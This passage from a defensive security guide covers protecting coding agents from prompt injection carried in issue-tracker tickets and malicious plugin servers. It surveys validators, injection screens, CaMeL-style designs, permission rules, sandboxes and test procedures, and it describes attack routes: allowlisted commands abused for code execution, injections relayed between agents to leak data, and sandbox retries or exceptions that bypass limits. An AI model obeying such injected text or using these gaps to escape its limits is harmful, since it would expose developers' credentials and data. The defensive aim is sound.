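    "status": { "enum": ["open", "in_progress", "closed"] },
    "title": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 120 },
    "description": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 4000 }
  },
  "required": ["number", "status", "title", "description"],
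  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

This harmless ticket passes:

```json
{
  "number": 4821,
  "status": "open",
  "title": "Invoice total leaves out tax",
  "description": "Invoice 1093 shows 100.00 but should show 120.00 with tax. Please run the invoice tests after the fix."
}
```

An attacker can do very little with the first two fields. The status can be wrong, but it can only be one of three words the developer chose. The number can only be an integer in the allowed range, and one more line of code compares it with the number the agent requested.

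The description in this ticket, however, ends with an instruction that the developer would want the agent to follow. A hostile instruction would pass the same check, because it too is a string of fewer than 4,000 characters. Lowering the limit would leave less room for an attack, but it would also cut off the error logs that customers paste into tickets, and even the title is long enough to hold an instruction.

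Some tasks don't need the free text. If the developer asks the agent to count the open tickets, the validator can remove each ticket's title and description, so no customer's words reach the model.

### Screening for hostile text

When the task needs the description, a validator can screen it for signs of an attack. A pattern screen, which searches for wording seen in earlier injections, is fast and easy to inspect, but a reworded attack can pass it. A classifier trained on injections can recognise some new wording, but its mistakes are harder to predict.

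*The Hidden Backdoor in Claude Code* (Oxenberg and Suisa, 2026) presents a pattern screen from the security company Lasso. The screen runs as a hook after each tool call and compares the result with more than 50 patterns. If one matches, the hook adds a warning to the context and lets the model continue with the original text. Oxenberg and Suisa chose not to block matching text because security documentation and legitimate code can also match. They don't report a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

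False alarms matter because malicious results are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 results are malicious, and a detector catches 90% of malicious results and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would catch 9 malicious results and wrongly flag about 100 harmless ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | About 100 | About 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | About 109 | About 9,891 | 10,000 |

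Only 9 of about 109 alarms (8%) are real attacks, and one attack gets through.

The assumed rate of one malicious result in 1,000 is also high for ordinary public text. Nakibly and Babo found about one hidden attack in 3.3 million items on GitHub. At that rate, the same detector would raise about 33,000 false alarms for each attack. If a company were being deliberately attacked, a much higher proportion of the alarms would be real.

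False alarms also add up within a session. If an agent reads 50 harmless results and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, with independent errors, there is about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99^50). Blocking the agent each time would be hard to tolerate. It would be better to restrict the agent temporarily, for example by turning off network commands until the developer has looked at the ticket. This may protect her credentials in a real attack, and checking a false alarm would take her only a minute.

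*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) say that detectors and models trained to resist injection remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt their text to the defence.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes content inspection as an arms race in which each new detector leads to a new way to evade it. The paper favours designs that classify data by its origin. If a system records that a sentence came from a customer, it can prevent that sentence from influencing the agent's actions without having to judge whether it is hostile.

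The dual-LLM pattern, named by Simon Willison, divides the work between two models. A privileged model can call tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. In the strict version, the privileged model doesn't read the quarantined model's answer either. It refers to the answer by a variable name, and ordinary code inserts the contents when a tool needs them.

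A looser version lets the privileged model see the answer if it consists of typed values, such as a number, a yes or no, or one item from a fixed list. For the issue tracker, the quarantined model might choose one of eight parts of the program, one of four kinds of bug and one of three levels of urgency. The developer wrote these options in advance, so there are only 8 × 4 × 3 = 96 possible answers. A hostile ticket could produce the wrong answer and send the agent to the wrong part of the program, but it could not add a request for her credentials. But no combination of these values can express "the total should be 120.00", so the privileged model would not receive that detail.

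Another design fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) studies an architecture in which a trusted planner turns the user's request into a list of tool calls and outputs. It defines an agent as secure if an injection lets an attacker learn nothing beyond what an agent faithfully following the plan would reveal. For example, if the user asks for a reply to a meeting invitation, the reply may reveal when she is free, because that is part of the task, but not her password.

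### CaMeL's results and costs

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) combines these ideas and also tracks where data came from. Suppose the developer asks a CaMeL agent to summarise ticket 4821 and send the summary to a colleague.

1. The privileged model sees her request and the list of tools, and writes a short Python program. The program fetches the ticket, has the quarantined model summarise it and sends the summary to the colleague.
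2. A special interpreter runs the program. It keeps the ticket in a variable whose contents the privileged model never sees.
3. The quarantined model reads the ticket and returns a summary. The interpreter records that the summary came from the ticket.
4. Before the message goes out, the interpreter checks a policy. The policy might require that the recipient's address came from the developer's request, and that this person may read the ticket.

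A malicious ticket can corrupt the summary, but it can't add a step that opens the credential file, because the program was complete before the interpreter fetched the ticket. If the program contains a branch, such as notifying a manager when a ticket is urgent, the ticket can affect whether that branch runs but can't create a new one.

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks with tools while some of the data contains injections. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. But even without an attack, CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks (30%). SecureClaw, the system the paper proposes, completed 59 (61%), though a small percentage of attacks succeeded against it.

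By contrast, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. The *SecureClaw* comparison came from the developers of a competing system and used an adapted version of CaMeL. The adaptation may have caused some of the failures. Turning on CaMeL's policy checks also halves the number of banking tasks it completes, according to Garby and colleagues, so a company that sees a high completion rate for CaMeL should ask whether the checks were on.

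CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and found that the median task required 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as it did without a defence. For tasks that involve operating a computer, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that the planning model accounted for most of the token use, because its plans had to cover every situation the agent might meet.

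Open-ended coding makes this problem worse. An agent fixing a bug runs the tests, reads the failure, opens a file and revises its diagnosis. The privileged model can't write that program in advance, because the right second step depends on the result of the first. It could plan again after each result, but then it would have to read the results, which the design is meant to prevent.

A fixed plan doesn't make the resulting code safe either. Suppose the plan is to have the quarantined model write a patch based on the ticket and then run the tests. A hostile ticket can't add a step to this plan, but it may influence the patch, and running the tests will execute the patch with the developer's access.

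### Successors from 2026

Hu and colleagues designed Twin Agent partly for software engineering. An Explore Agent reads the bug report and the repository but can't execute anything. A separate Safe Agent runs commands and edits files without seeing the report. At each step, the Explore Agent can send the Safe Agent a short hint about what to do next, which the system truncates or blocks if it exceeds the limit. For the invoice ticket, the hint might be "add tax to the total". Hints can express more than a fixed list of values can, and the agents can change course as they learn more.

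Hu and colleagues tested the design on a version of SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from GitHub projects, with hostile instructions added to the bug reports. They report that it prevented the attacks while preserving most of the agent's usefulness. Its security depends on the observation that successful injections against the strongest current models tend to be long. A short injection that worked would pass the length limit, so the system also screens each hint with a detector. In the coding version, the Safe Agent still reads repository files and command output, so hostile text planted there could reach it directly.

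Coding agents increasingly pass work to subagents, which creates another gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read job applications from a database, one coordinated the work and one sent messages. Each agent treated the database text as untrusted when it arrived as a tool result. But the coordinator summarized it in its instructions to the messaging agent, which treated the whole instruction as coming from its user. An injection in the database led the messaging agent to email the applicants' details to an outsider.

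Multi-CaMeL is a proposed defense that sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On an extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The test was fairly easy, since few attacks succeeded even without CaMeL, and it was run without policy checks. Agents also completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, although the loss was modest for the strongest models.

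It is difficult to track where data came from once a model has rewritten it. In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow a value from one variable to the next. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that a language model may paraphrase or summarise hostile text, and that the text may affect a later decision even if none of it is copied. The cautious solution is to treat everything a model produces after reading untrusted text as untrusted too, but in a coding session that would soon cover almost everything. The study's tool, NeuroTaint, instead reconstructs the likely influence after the session, which helps an investigator but is too late to stop any harmful action that resulted.

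*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes two systems that act during the session. Fides labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness and enforces those labels. Agent-Sentry checks whether untrusted sources have influenced the arguments of a sensitive tool call.

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tracking can miss some flows of information, and argue that such a guarantee covers only the flows that are tracked. They built a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label, and checked their proofs about it by computer. Attacks on an agent written in the language succeeded in two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Banking tasks are much more predictable than debugging, so these results are weak evidence about coding.

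### Checking the action

The harness can check the actions a model requests, whatever the model has read. The weakest common method is a list of "safe" commands that run without approval. *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes how the firm used such commands to achieve code execution in three popular agents. The agents allowed programs for searching files or running tests but did not adequately check the options passed to them. Some of those programs have options that start another program or write a file. Trail of Bits considers such lists fundamentally flawed without a sandbox because there are too many combinations of options to filter.

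A better method gives the model a small set of fixed operations, each with its own code to check the arguments. If the agent needs to search the project for a phrase from the ticket, the operation could use the search program ripgrep:

```python
subprocess.run(
    ["rg", "--fixed-strings", "--", term, "src"],
    shell=False,
    timeout=10,
)
```

The model supplies only `term`. Before this code runs, the harness checks that the term is a string, has a reasonable length and contains no control characters. Ripgrep treats what follows the two hyphens as the search text and the folder to search, even if the text looks like an option. The code passes the arguments as a list and doesn't use a shell, so punctuation in the term can't start a second command.

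Some programs don't support the separator. For those, the operation can reject any value that starts with a hyphen. If the model supplies a file path, the harness should resolve it to its real location, following any symbolic links, and then check that the location is inside the project.

The same separation between code and data matters when an agent writes programs that call MCP tools. This approach saves tokens because intermediate results stay out of the context, but Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) found in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* that hostile tool results could influence the code being executed. Error messages are a particular risk, since the model often receives them word for word and uses them to write the next version of the program. The paper treats both tool results and error messages as under an attacker's control. The generated program should therefore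 receive a ticket's text as a value and never insert it into source code.

Fixed operations suit an agent that sorts tickets or searches code. They protect less when an agent can both edit a project and run its tests, because the agent can put almost any command in a test file. The "run tests" operation will then execute that command even if the operation's arguments are safe. Trail of Bits therefore ranks fixed operations above lists of safe commands but below sandboxing.

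### The validator as trusted code

A validator checks only what the plugin returns, so it can't stop a malicious server from copying the cloud credential file and then returning a valid ticket.

The validator is also one more program that the developer has to trust. If it runs as a hook, it normally has her full access, and it may see the contents of every file and command result that passes through the agent. It also has to parse text from attackers, so a flaw in it could give them a new way into the machine. A ready-made validator therefore needs the same review and pinning as any other plugin. A short program that the developer can read in full, with no network access and few dependencies, is better than a larger one advertised as detecting more.

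She should also check what the validator adds to the context. A warning that quotes a suspicious sentence would present other people's text as the validator's own, repeating Hookify's mistake. The warning should contain only fixed wording and the ticket number, and the original text should go in a log that the model can't read.

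## Limiting what the agent and its plugins can reach

Unlike a filter for hostile text, a limit on access doesn't have to recognise an attack. The developer first decides what access the task needs, then finds limits that cover every process that might try to access more. The second step takes some care because a coding agent's sandbox often covers only part of a session.

### Starting from the task

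The developer lists the files, commands, network addresses and credentials needed to fix the invoice bug. The agent and the issue-tracker server get separate lists because they are separate processes with different jobs.

| | The agent needs | The tracker server needs | Both can reach by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | The invoice project | Its own folder and settings | Every file the developer can open |
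| Commands | The test runner, a search program and local Git commands | None | Every program on the laptop |
| Network addresses | The model provider's | The tracker's | Any address |
| Credentials | A login for the model provider | A token that can read tickets | The SSH key, the cloud credentials and any tokens in environment variables |

The agent should not have access to anything that appears only in the last column. She can remove some of that access without any special setting, for example by deleting a cloud key she no longer uses or starting the agent from a terminal that has no access tokens in its environment.

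The first list of allowed addresses is usually too short. If the tests turn out to need a package from a public registry, for example, the developer can add that one address. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* similarly recommends giving a blocked command the narrow access it needs instead of running it outside the sandbox.

### Three layers and what each one covers

Lecture slides from UT Austin distinguish between what an agent can touch and when it must ask for permission. Permission rules control both, but only for tool calls, and the harness enforces them. A shell sandbox limits what the commands run by the model can touch, and the operating system enforces it. A container or virtual machine puts the whole agent inside one boundary, including the processes that the harness starts by itself.

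The table shows the coverage in Claude Code, based on Anthropic's sandbox documentation, which names versions up to 2.1.285.

| Layer | Shell commands | File tools | Hooks | Local MCP servers | Remote MCP servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission rules | Yes, by the text of the command | Yes | No | Only the model's calls to their tools | Only the model's calls to their tools |
| Shell sandbox | Yes | No | No | No | No |
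| Container or virtual machine around the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the agent starts them inside it | Only the connection to them |

The second row surprises many users. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* (August 2026) says the most common mistake is to assume that the built-in sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. A malicious issue-tracker server would run outside the sandbox, with the developer's full access, as would a plugin's hooks and background monitors.

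No protection on the laptop can limit what a remote server does on its own machine, and a firewall may not control the connection to that server either. In one OpenAI service for building agents, remote MCP connections start from OpenAI's own systems, so they don't pass through a firewall around the user's environment.

### Permission rules

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides, even if a later rule is more specific. For example, if one rule denies every command of a cloud provider's program, a rule allowing a single harmless command has no effect. A setting elsewhere cannot override a deny rule either, according to Anthropic's permissions documentation, which mentions versions up to 2.1.292. Deny rules are therefore a good way to block access to files that the agent should never open.

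Rules can apply to a single plugin tool. If the tracker's server offered tools for editing and deleting tickets, the developer could deny those by name and allow only the lookup. She could not deny the whole server and allow one tool, because the deny rule would override the exception. Denying a tool outright also removes it from the model's context, so an attacker can't use its description for tool poisoning. Rules in a settings file match MCP tools only by name, so she would need a hook to limit which tickets the agent can fetch.

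Rules about shell commands are less dependable because they match the text of a command, and the same command written differently may not match. Anthropic therefore says such a rule is not a security boundary around the program it names.

Rules about files have a similar gap. A rule that denies reading the credential file covers the built-in file tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognises as file readers. It does not cover a script that opens the file itself, as a project's tests could. Only the operating system can stop such a script from reading the file.

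Ordinary hooks can't override a deny rule, but mods, the plugin functions that run inside Claude Code, can approve a call that a deny rule blocks if the machine has no managed settings (settings that an administrator controls) and the user isn't logged in through a Team or Enterprise plan. An individual developer should therefore assume that a plugin with a mod can override her deny rules.

Strict policies for individual tools can also block legitimate work. CaMeL's policy checks, for example, halved the number of banking tasks it completed. The same problem is likely wherever a rule's author can't predict what a task will need. Bug fixes are hard to predict in detail, which is a reason to use only a few firm deny rules and rely on the sandbox to limit everything else.

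### Lists of safe commands

Some harnesses keep a list of seemingly harmless commands that run without approval, to save the user time. Trail of Bits' attacks on three popular agents showed that such a list gives weak protection without a sandbox when the harness doesn't adequately check each program's options.

Besides a sandbox or, failing that, operations with checked arguments, Trail of Bits advises developers of agents to:

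- cut the list down drastically if nothing checks the arguments;
- compare the list regularly with public catalogues of legitimate programs that attackers misuse;
- log every command;
- return to the user for approval when a chain of tool calls looks suspicious.

It advises users to be careful about granting broad access, consider using a container, and keep credentials away from the agent where possible.

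Claude Code also has a built-in list, but it checks a command's options as well as its name, and in manual mode it asks for approval when it can't parse a command. Users can't change the list, which includes programs that print a file's contents. These programs run without a permission prompt in every mode, though in auto mode the classifier may review them first. A deny rule for the credential file still applies to them.

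### Approval fatigue

Users who are asked to approve every command may stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) calls this approval fatigue. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so the user learns that approving is nearly always right. A harmful command appears in the same dialog and looks much like the others, so the user may approve it too.

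A sandbox can replace many of these prompts. In Claude Code's auto-allow mode, most sandboxed commands run without a prompt because the sandbox is expected to contain their effects. Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use.

This figure measures only the reduction in permission prompts. It doesn't show how many harmful commands the sandbox stopped, or whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully. A badly configured sandbox that let commands read the whole disk and contact any address could produce the same reduction. The comparison is also from October 2025, when Claude Code asked for permission before most operations. Sessions now start in auto mode by default, so the reduction for a new user may be smaller.

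The same post also stated that a compromised Claude Code can't steal the user's SSH keys, which is too strong a claim for the default configuration. According to Anthropic's current documentation, sandboxed commands can read credential files unless the user blocks access to them, and the file tools run outside the sandbox. With those defaults, the keys are safe only if nothing the agent uses can send them out.

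### Claude Code's shell sandbox

The sandbox is off by default. The user turns it on with the `/sandbox` command or in a settings file. It works on macOS, Linux and WSL2 (the Linux environment inside Windows), but not on Windows itself.

Once the sandbox is on, a shell command and every process it starts can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any directories the user has added. They can read almost every file on the computer. They can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each requested hostname against an initially empty list of allowed addresses.

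The sandbox blocks writes to the files from which Claude Code loads settings, skills, hooks and server definitions, even inside the project folder. It also blocks writes to shell startup files, editor settings and Git hooks there. A sandboxed command therefore can't add a session-start hook to the project's settings, which would let one successful injection affect later sessions.

Several defaults favour convenience, and a user who relies on the sandbox for security should change them.

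- If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a Linux package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. With `failIfUnavailable` set to true, Claude Code exits instead, so the sandbox fails closed.
- If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may request a retry outside it. In manual mode the user decides, and in auto mode a classifier does. An existing allow rule for the command approves the retry with no prompt at all. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false turns these retries off.
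- If a command contacts an address that isn't on the list, someone or something can approve it on the spot. In auto mode, the model names the addresses a command needs and the classifier reviews them. The `strictAllowlist` setting refuses every address outside the list.
- A project's settings can name commands that run outside the sandbox. Anthropic closes this gap in version 2.1.285 and later if an administrator turns off retries in managed settings, or if the user does so in a file that she passes with the `--settings` option at launch. Claude Code then ignores sandbox exceptions in the repository's own files.

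For the developer's SSH folder and credential file, a deny rule for the Read tool is a better choice than a read restriction in the sandbox settings. The deny rule also becomes part of the sandbox configuration, so it covers both the file tools and shell commands, whereas the sandbox restriction covers only shell commands.

The web tools also need their own rule. WebFetch, Claude Code's tool for opening web pages, runs outside the sandbox, so the list of allowed addresses doesn't restrict it.

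### Why file and network limits depend on each other

If the sandbox limited only files, a hostile ticket could still lead the agent to send the company's source code to an attacker, since the task requires the agent to read that code. Any secret the developer forgot to block could leak the same way. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files, so it blocks only those she names.

Limiting network access without limiting file access also fails, but more slowly. A command that can write anywhere could change a shell startup file in the developer's home folder. The next time she opened a terminal, the attacker's code would run outside the sandbox with full network access. Anthropic explains why each limit needs the other and warns users to check that an exception to one doesn't undo the other.

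The network limit also depends on which addresses are on the list. Allowing a large hosting site such as github.com lets a command upload data to any repository there that it has credentials for, including one the attacker controls. By default, the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can check the hostname but not the contents. It relies on the hostname the program supplies, and Anthropic acknowledges that some techniques exploit this to reach addresses that aren't on the list. Users who need a stronger guarantee can run their own proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

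Since version 2.1.284, the proxy blocks even a permitted hostname if it resolves only to a local address. This matters most on cloud machines, where a special local address can return credentials to any process that requests them.

### Codex and GitHub Copilot

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* mentions Codex versions only up to 0.115, well before 0.146.0, which fixed Plugin4Shell, so users of a newer release should check each entry in the table. The Copilot column follows GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*. GitHub describes its sandboxes as a public preview, subject to change.

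| | Claude Code | Codex | GitHub Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on by default? | No | Yes | No |
| Where can commands write? | The project, a temporary folder and added directories | The workspace, except its `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders | The current folder, temporary folders, Git metadata and some caches |
| What can they read? | Almost the whole computer | The stated defaults restrict writing | The repository and selected system and tool folders, but not the whole home folder |
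| What can they contact? | Nothing until the user or classifier approves it | Nothing | Any internet address, but not the local network |
| Can a command run outside? | Yes, unless the user turns retries off | Yes, with approval | Yes, with approval, unless the user turns requests off |
| Does it run on Windows itself? | No | Yes | Yes, on recent versions of Windows 11 |

By default, Copilot's sandbox restricts file reads tightly and network access loosely, while Claude Code's does the reverse. A developer who turns on Copilot's sandbox should therefore check the network settings first, and one who turns on Claude Code's should start with the file-read settings. Codex gives the most protection by default, but if the user turns on network access without the network proxy feature, commands can contact any address.

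It is less clear whether the sandboxes cover plugins. GitHub said in June 2026 that the first release of Copilot's sandbox focused on shell commands that Copilot starts. Its current documentation refers to local MCP servers and language servers running inside the sandbox, which would cover more than Claude Code's does. OpenAI says the Codex sandbox limits commands that the model generates. A server that Codex starts when a project opens may not count as a model-generated command, so an assessor should assume that it runs outside the sandbox until a test shows otherwise.

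Codex always asks for approval before calling an MCP tool that is annotated as destructive. This helps prevent accidents when a plugin labels its tools correctly, but a malicious server can leave the annotation out.

All three products let the user turn off these limits. In Codex, "full access" means no sandbox and no approval prompts. Copilot CLI has options that allow every tool, and GitHub's *Allowing tools* suggests considering a local or cloud sandbox before using those options.

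### A boundary around the whole agent

Running the agent itself inside a boundary closes the gaps in the shell sandbox. Anthropic lists several ways to do this, which differ mainly in how strong they are and how much work they take.

The lightest option is the sandbox runtime, a separate program that applies the same kind of isolation as the shell sandbox to any process. It can wrap all of Claude Code, so that file tools, hooks and local MCP servers are isolated too, or just a single MCP server, which suits the issue tracker. The runtime is still a research preview. If its default settings file is missing, it starts anyway with its built-in limits, so starting without an error doesn't mean the user's settings loaded.

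Wrapping the whole agent in a sandbox creates another problem, because Claude Code needs to write to its own configuration folder. A hostile session could add a hook there, which would run without a sandbox the next time the user started Claude Code normally. Anthropic advises users to deny writes to the configuration files inside that folder and, after an unattended run, to review whatever stayed writable.

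A container gives the agent its own view of the file system, with the project folder mounted into it, so the developer's SSH key isn't there unless she adds it. Anthropic publishes an example container with a firewall that allows connections only to listed addresses, and says this kind of setup supports unattended work without permission prompts. OpenAI is more cautious, warning that if Codex's own sandbox is off, a malicious project can steal anything inside such a container, including the Codex login. It recommends this arrangement only for trusted repositories. The two positions are compatible because the container protects the laptop but not what the developer puts in the container.

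She can also undo the isolation by accident. Mounting her home folder in the container exposes her keys again. Giving the container access to the control socket of Docker, the program that runs containers, effectively gives it control of the host machine.

Containers share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel may let a process escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and Anthropic considers it the strongest separation. Docker offers a small virtual machine for coding agents, and in Docker's *Copilot* guide the user supplies the GitHub token as a stored secret. A cloud session runs in the vendor's virtual machine and doesn't involve the developer's laptop.

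Anthropic considers the shell sandbox alone insufficient for unattended work because it constrains only shell commands. Adding the auto-mode classifier doesn't make it sufficient, because the classifier evaluates one action at a time and doesn't limit what an approved action can reach.

### Credentials that are worth less to a thief

Some credentials have to be within reach, such as the token the tracker's server needs to fetch a ticket. The developer can still reduce what a thief gains from that token by limiting what it can do and how long it works.

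The developer has already decided to replace her full-access token with a read-only one. She can also limit the new token to the invoice project and make it expire after a day. Expiry helps most when an attacker collects stolen tokens and uses them later. It does little against a program that uses the token within seconds, so the narrow scope matters more.

OpenAI applies this principle in its agent service. The key inside the agent's environment can only connect that environment to the service. OpenAI warns that code written by the agent can read this key. It tells developers to keep the more powerful application key elsewhere and to replace keys when needed.

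Claude Code can also keep a real credential, such as a token, out of the sandbox by giving the sandboxed command a placeholder instead. When the command sends a request to a permitted address, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value. A command that copies its environment variables to an attacker would send only the placeholder. This requires the proxy to decrypt the traffic, and for credentials in files it works only on Linux and WSL2. On macOS, Claude Code blocks access to the file instead.

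Copilot's sandbox also hides Git and GitHub logins by default, and users can choose other environment variables to hide. It doesn't hide secrets in credential files. GitHub says that a command the user allows to run outside the sandbox may receive the real values, so approving a command to fix a failed build can expose every token in the environment.

A placeholder keeps a hostile command from stealing the real credential, but the command can still send authenticated requests to the permitted address while the session lasts. To guard against this, Anthropic's cloud sessions use a proxy outside the sandbox. When the agent pushes code, the proxy checks the request, for example confirming that it goes to the configured branch, before attaching the real token.

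None of these measures covers the other processes on the laptop. Claude Code's credential settings apply only to sandboxed shell commands, so a hook or a local server still starts with the developer's environment variables. A separate setting, `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB`, strips credentials from every process that Claude Code starts.

### A policy for the issue-tracker plugin

The developer can now write her policy in plain language before she translates it into settings.

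1. The agent may read and edit the invoice project. It may not read the SSH folder or the cloud credentials, and it may not change its own settings.
2. Its commands have no network access. If the tests need a package, the developer installs it herself.
3. The agent may not open web pages.
4. The agent may commit changes locally. The developer reviews them and pushes them from another terminal.
5. The tracker's server may read its own folder and contact the tracker, and nothing else.
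6. Its token can only read tickets in the invoice project, and it expires each day.
7. If the sandbox can't start, neither does the agent. No command may run outside it.

For Claude Code, the main part of this policy fits in a short file, written for a machine that keeps its cloud credentials in the default AWS folder.

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": [
      "Read(~/.ssh/**)",
      "Read(~/.aws/**)",
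      "Edit(.claude/**)",
      "Edit(.mcp.json)",
      "WebFetch",
      "WebSearch"
    ]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

She passes the file with `--settings` at launch so that a repository can't add exceptions, and turns on `strictAllowlist` with no addresses listed. The file doesn't enforce the fifth rule, because the tracker's server runs outside the shell sandbox. She therefore changes the server's startup command again to make the sandbox runtime start the pinned program with its own limits on files and addresses.

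The table below compares what an attacker could reach before and after these limits are applied. The two right-hand columns distinguish a server whose code is malicious from a legitimate server that returns a malicious ticket.

| Target | Before, by either route | After, with a malicious server | After, with a hostile ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH key and cloud credentials | Readable | Blocked by the runtime | Blocked by the deny rules and the shell sandbox |
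| The invoice project | Readable and writable | Blocked by the runtime | Readable and writable, because the task requires it |
| Other files on the laptop | Readable, and mostly writable | Blocked by the runtime | Mostly readable, but shell commands can't change them |
| Tickets | Readable, editable and deletable | Readable within the invoice project | Readable within the invoice project |
| Addresses for sending data out | Any | The tracker only | None from shell commands or web tools |
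| Settings that affect later sessions | Writable | Blocked by the runtime | Blocked in the project by the deny rules and the shell sandbox |

The weakest entry is the one for other files. A hostile ticket could still lead the agent to read last year's tax return, although the agent would have trouble sending it anywhere. The developer can restrict such reads with `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, which makes the file tools refuse paths outside the project and also keeps sandboxed commands from reading most of her personal files.

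This arrangement is manageable for one reviewed plugin with one server. With several plugins, or with one that has hooks or monitors, she would need a separate wrapper for each process and could easily miss one. Putting the whole agent in a container is then simpler. In either case, she has to test the limits on her own machine, because a deny rule with a misspelled path won't block access to the intended one.

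### Risks that remain

The most serious remaining risk is the project's own code. The agent must be able to edit it, so a hostile ticket may lead the model to add a harmful line to a test or a build script. That line can do little inside the sandbox, but when the developer runs the tests in her ordinary terminal, or a build server runs them after she pushes, it has whatever access those environments provide. She should read the changes before running them outside the sandbox. OpenAI's advice for Codex makes this easier by recommending that developers start from a clean branch, commit often, and review the agent's work like any other contribution.

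Data can also leave through the addresses the sandbox allows. A malicious server can contact the tracker, and the sandbox can't distinguish a ticket lookup from a request that hides stolen data. The server in this example has almost nothing to steal except tickets, but one that needed access to the source code would be a much greater concern. The harness also sends the model provider the prompts and every file the agent reads, with or without a sandbox.

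A connected service can follow its own rules and still do harm. If the token could edit tickets, a misled agent could close a hundred of them or write customers' details into a public one, and every request would be valid. The read-only token in this example prevents that. For plugins that have to make changes, such as one that deploys a website, the developer can require approval for each change, preferably on a screen that shows exactly what will happen.

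Finally, sandboxes have flaws. Anthropic says its sandbox reduces risk but is not a complete isolation boundary. Settings that make it compatible with more tools often weaken it, including those that let it run inside an unprivileged container or let macOS programs control each other. A flaw in the sandbox or the kernel could also expose everything at once. Removing unneeded credentials from the laptop is therefore worthwhile even when a sandbox already blocks access to them.

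## Testing the defences, monitoring and responding to a compromise

The developer has configured her limits but not yet tested them. She can test them with a harmless simulated attack, on a machine where a failure would do no damage. The logs she uses to check the results will also help her notice a real attack and decide how to respond.

### A test on a disposable machine

She creates a virtual machine, installs the same version of the agent with the same settings, and copies in the invoice project. She puts no SSH key, cloud credentials or tracker token on the machine. The agent still needs a key for the model provider, so she creates a separate one with a low spending limit and revokes it after the test.

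She replaces the issue-tracker plugin with a test plugin she has written. Its server offers the same ticket lookup, starts inside the same sandbox wrapper and passes its results through the same validator, but always returns a ticket she has prepared. The ticket describes the invoice bug and also asks for something the fix doesn't require, such as creating an empty, uniquely named file in her home folder. This marker file is harmless and easy to check for.

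She also puts a dummy credential in the folder where the cloud provider's tools normally keep the real one. It grants no access and contains a random string that appears nowhere else. A second version of the ticket contains a request for this file. If the string appears in the session transcript, the agent has read the file. If it appears in the log of a small test server she runs nearby, data has left the machine. She puts another copy in a folder not listed in any deny rule to see what would happen to a secret she forgot to list.

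A clean result means little if the test could not have detected a failure, so she begins with the limits off and asks the agent directly to create the marker file and open the dummy credential. Both actions should succeed and appear in her logs. She then turns the limits back on and repeats the requests. The model will probably try to carry them out because they come from her, so this tests the limits even if the model would have ignored the ticket.

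Anthropic documents a similar check for Claude Code's sandbox, in which the user asks Claude to create a file called `sandbox-probe` in the home folder. If Claude offers to retry the failed command outside the sandbox, the user should decline. Typing the command at Claude Code's `!` prompt is not a valid test, because commands entered there usually run outside the sandbox.

### Testing the plugin's process without the model

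A malicious server can open files whether or not the model follows any instruction, so the server's process needs a separate test. The developer replaces the server with a short program and starts it with the same command and wrapper. The program tries to open the dummy credential, create the marker file and connect to her test server. All three attempts should fail. She then runs the program once without the wrapper to confirm that the wrapper, not a bug in the program, caused the failures.

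No model decision is involved here, so a few runs are enough. The operating system should apply the same rule every time.

She can also run the real, pinned server in the virtual machine, with a token for an empty test project, and check the files and addresses it uses against the list from her review.

### Four outcomes

For each run with a prepared ticket, the developer records one of four outcomes.

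| Outcome | What she finds | What it is evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | The agent fixed the bug and never tried the extra action | The model |
| Attempted and blocked | The logs show an attempt, but there is no marker file and the dummy string stayed in its file | The controls |
| Completed | The marker file exists, or the agent read the dummy credential | Both, because the model obeyed and no control stopped it |
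| Ordinary task failed | The invoice bug is still there, or the agent gave no answer | The cost of the defences |

If the model ignores the ticket, the deny rules and the sandbox haven't been tested. The model could ignore sixty tickets even if the sandbox never started. Those results are also weak evidence of how next month's model would behave, or how this one would respond to a ticket with different wording. A blocked attempt shows that a control worked after the model failed, and the same control should stop the same action for any model.

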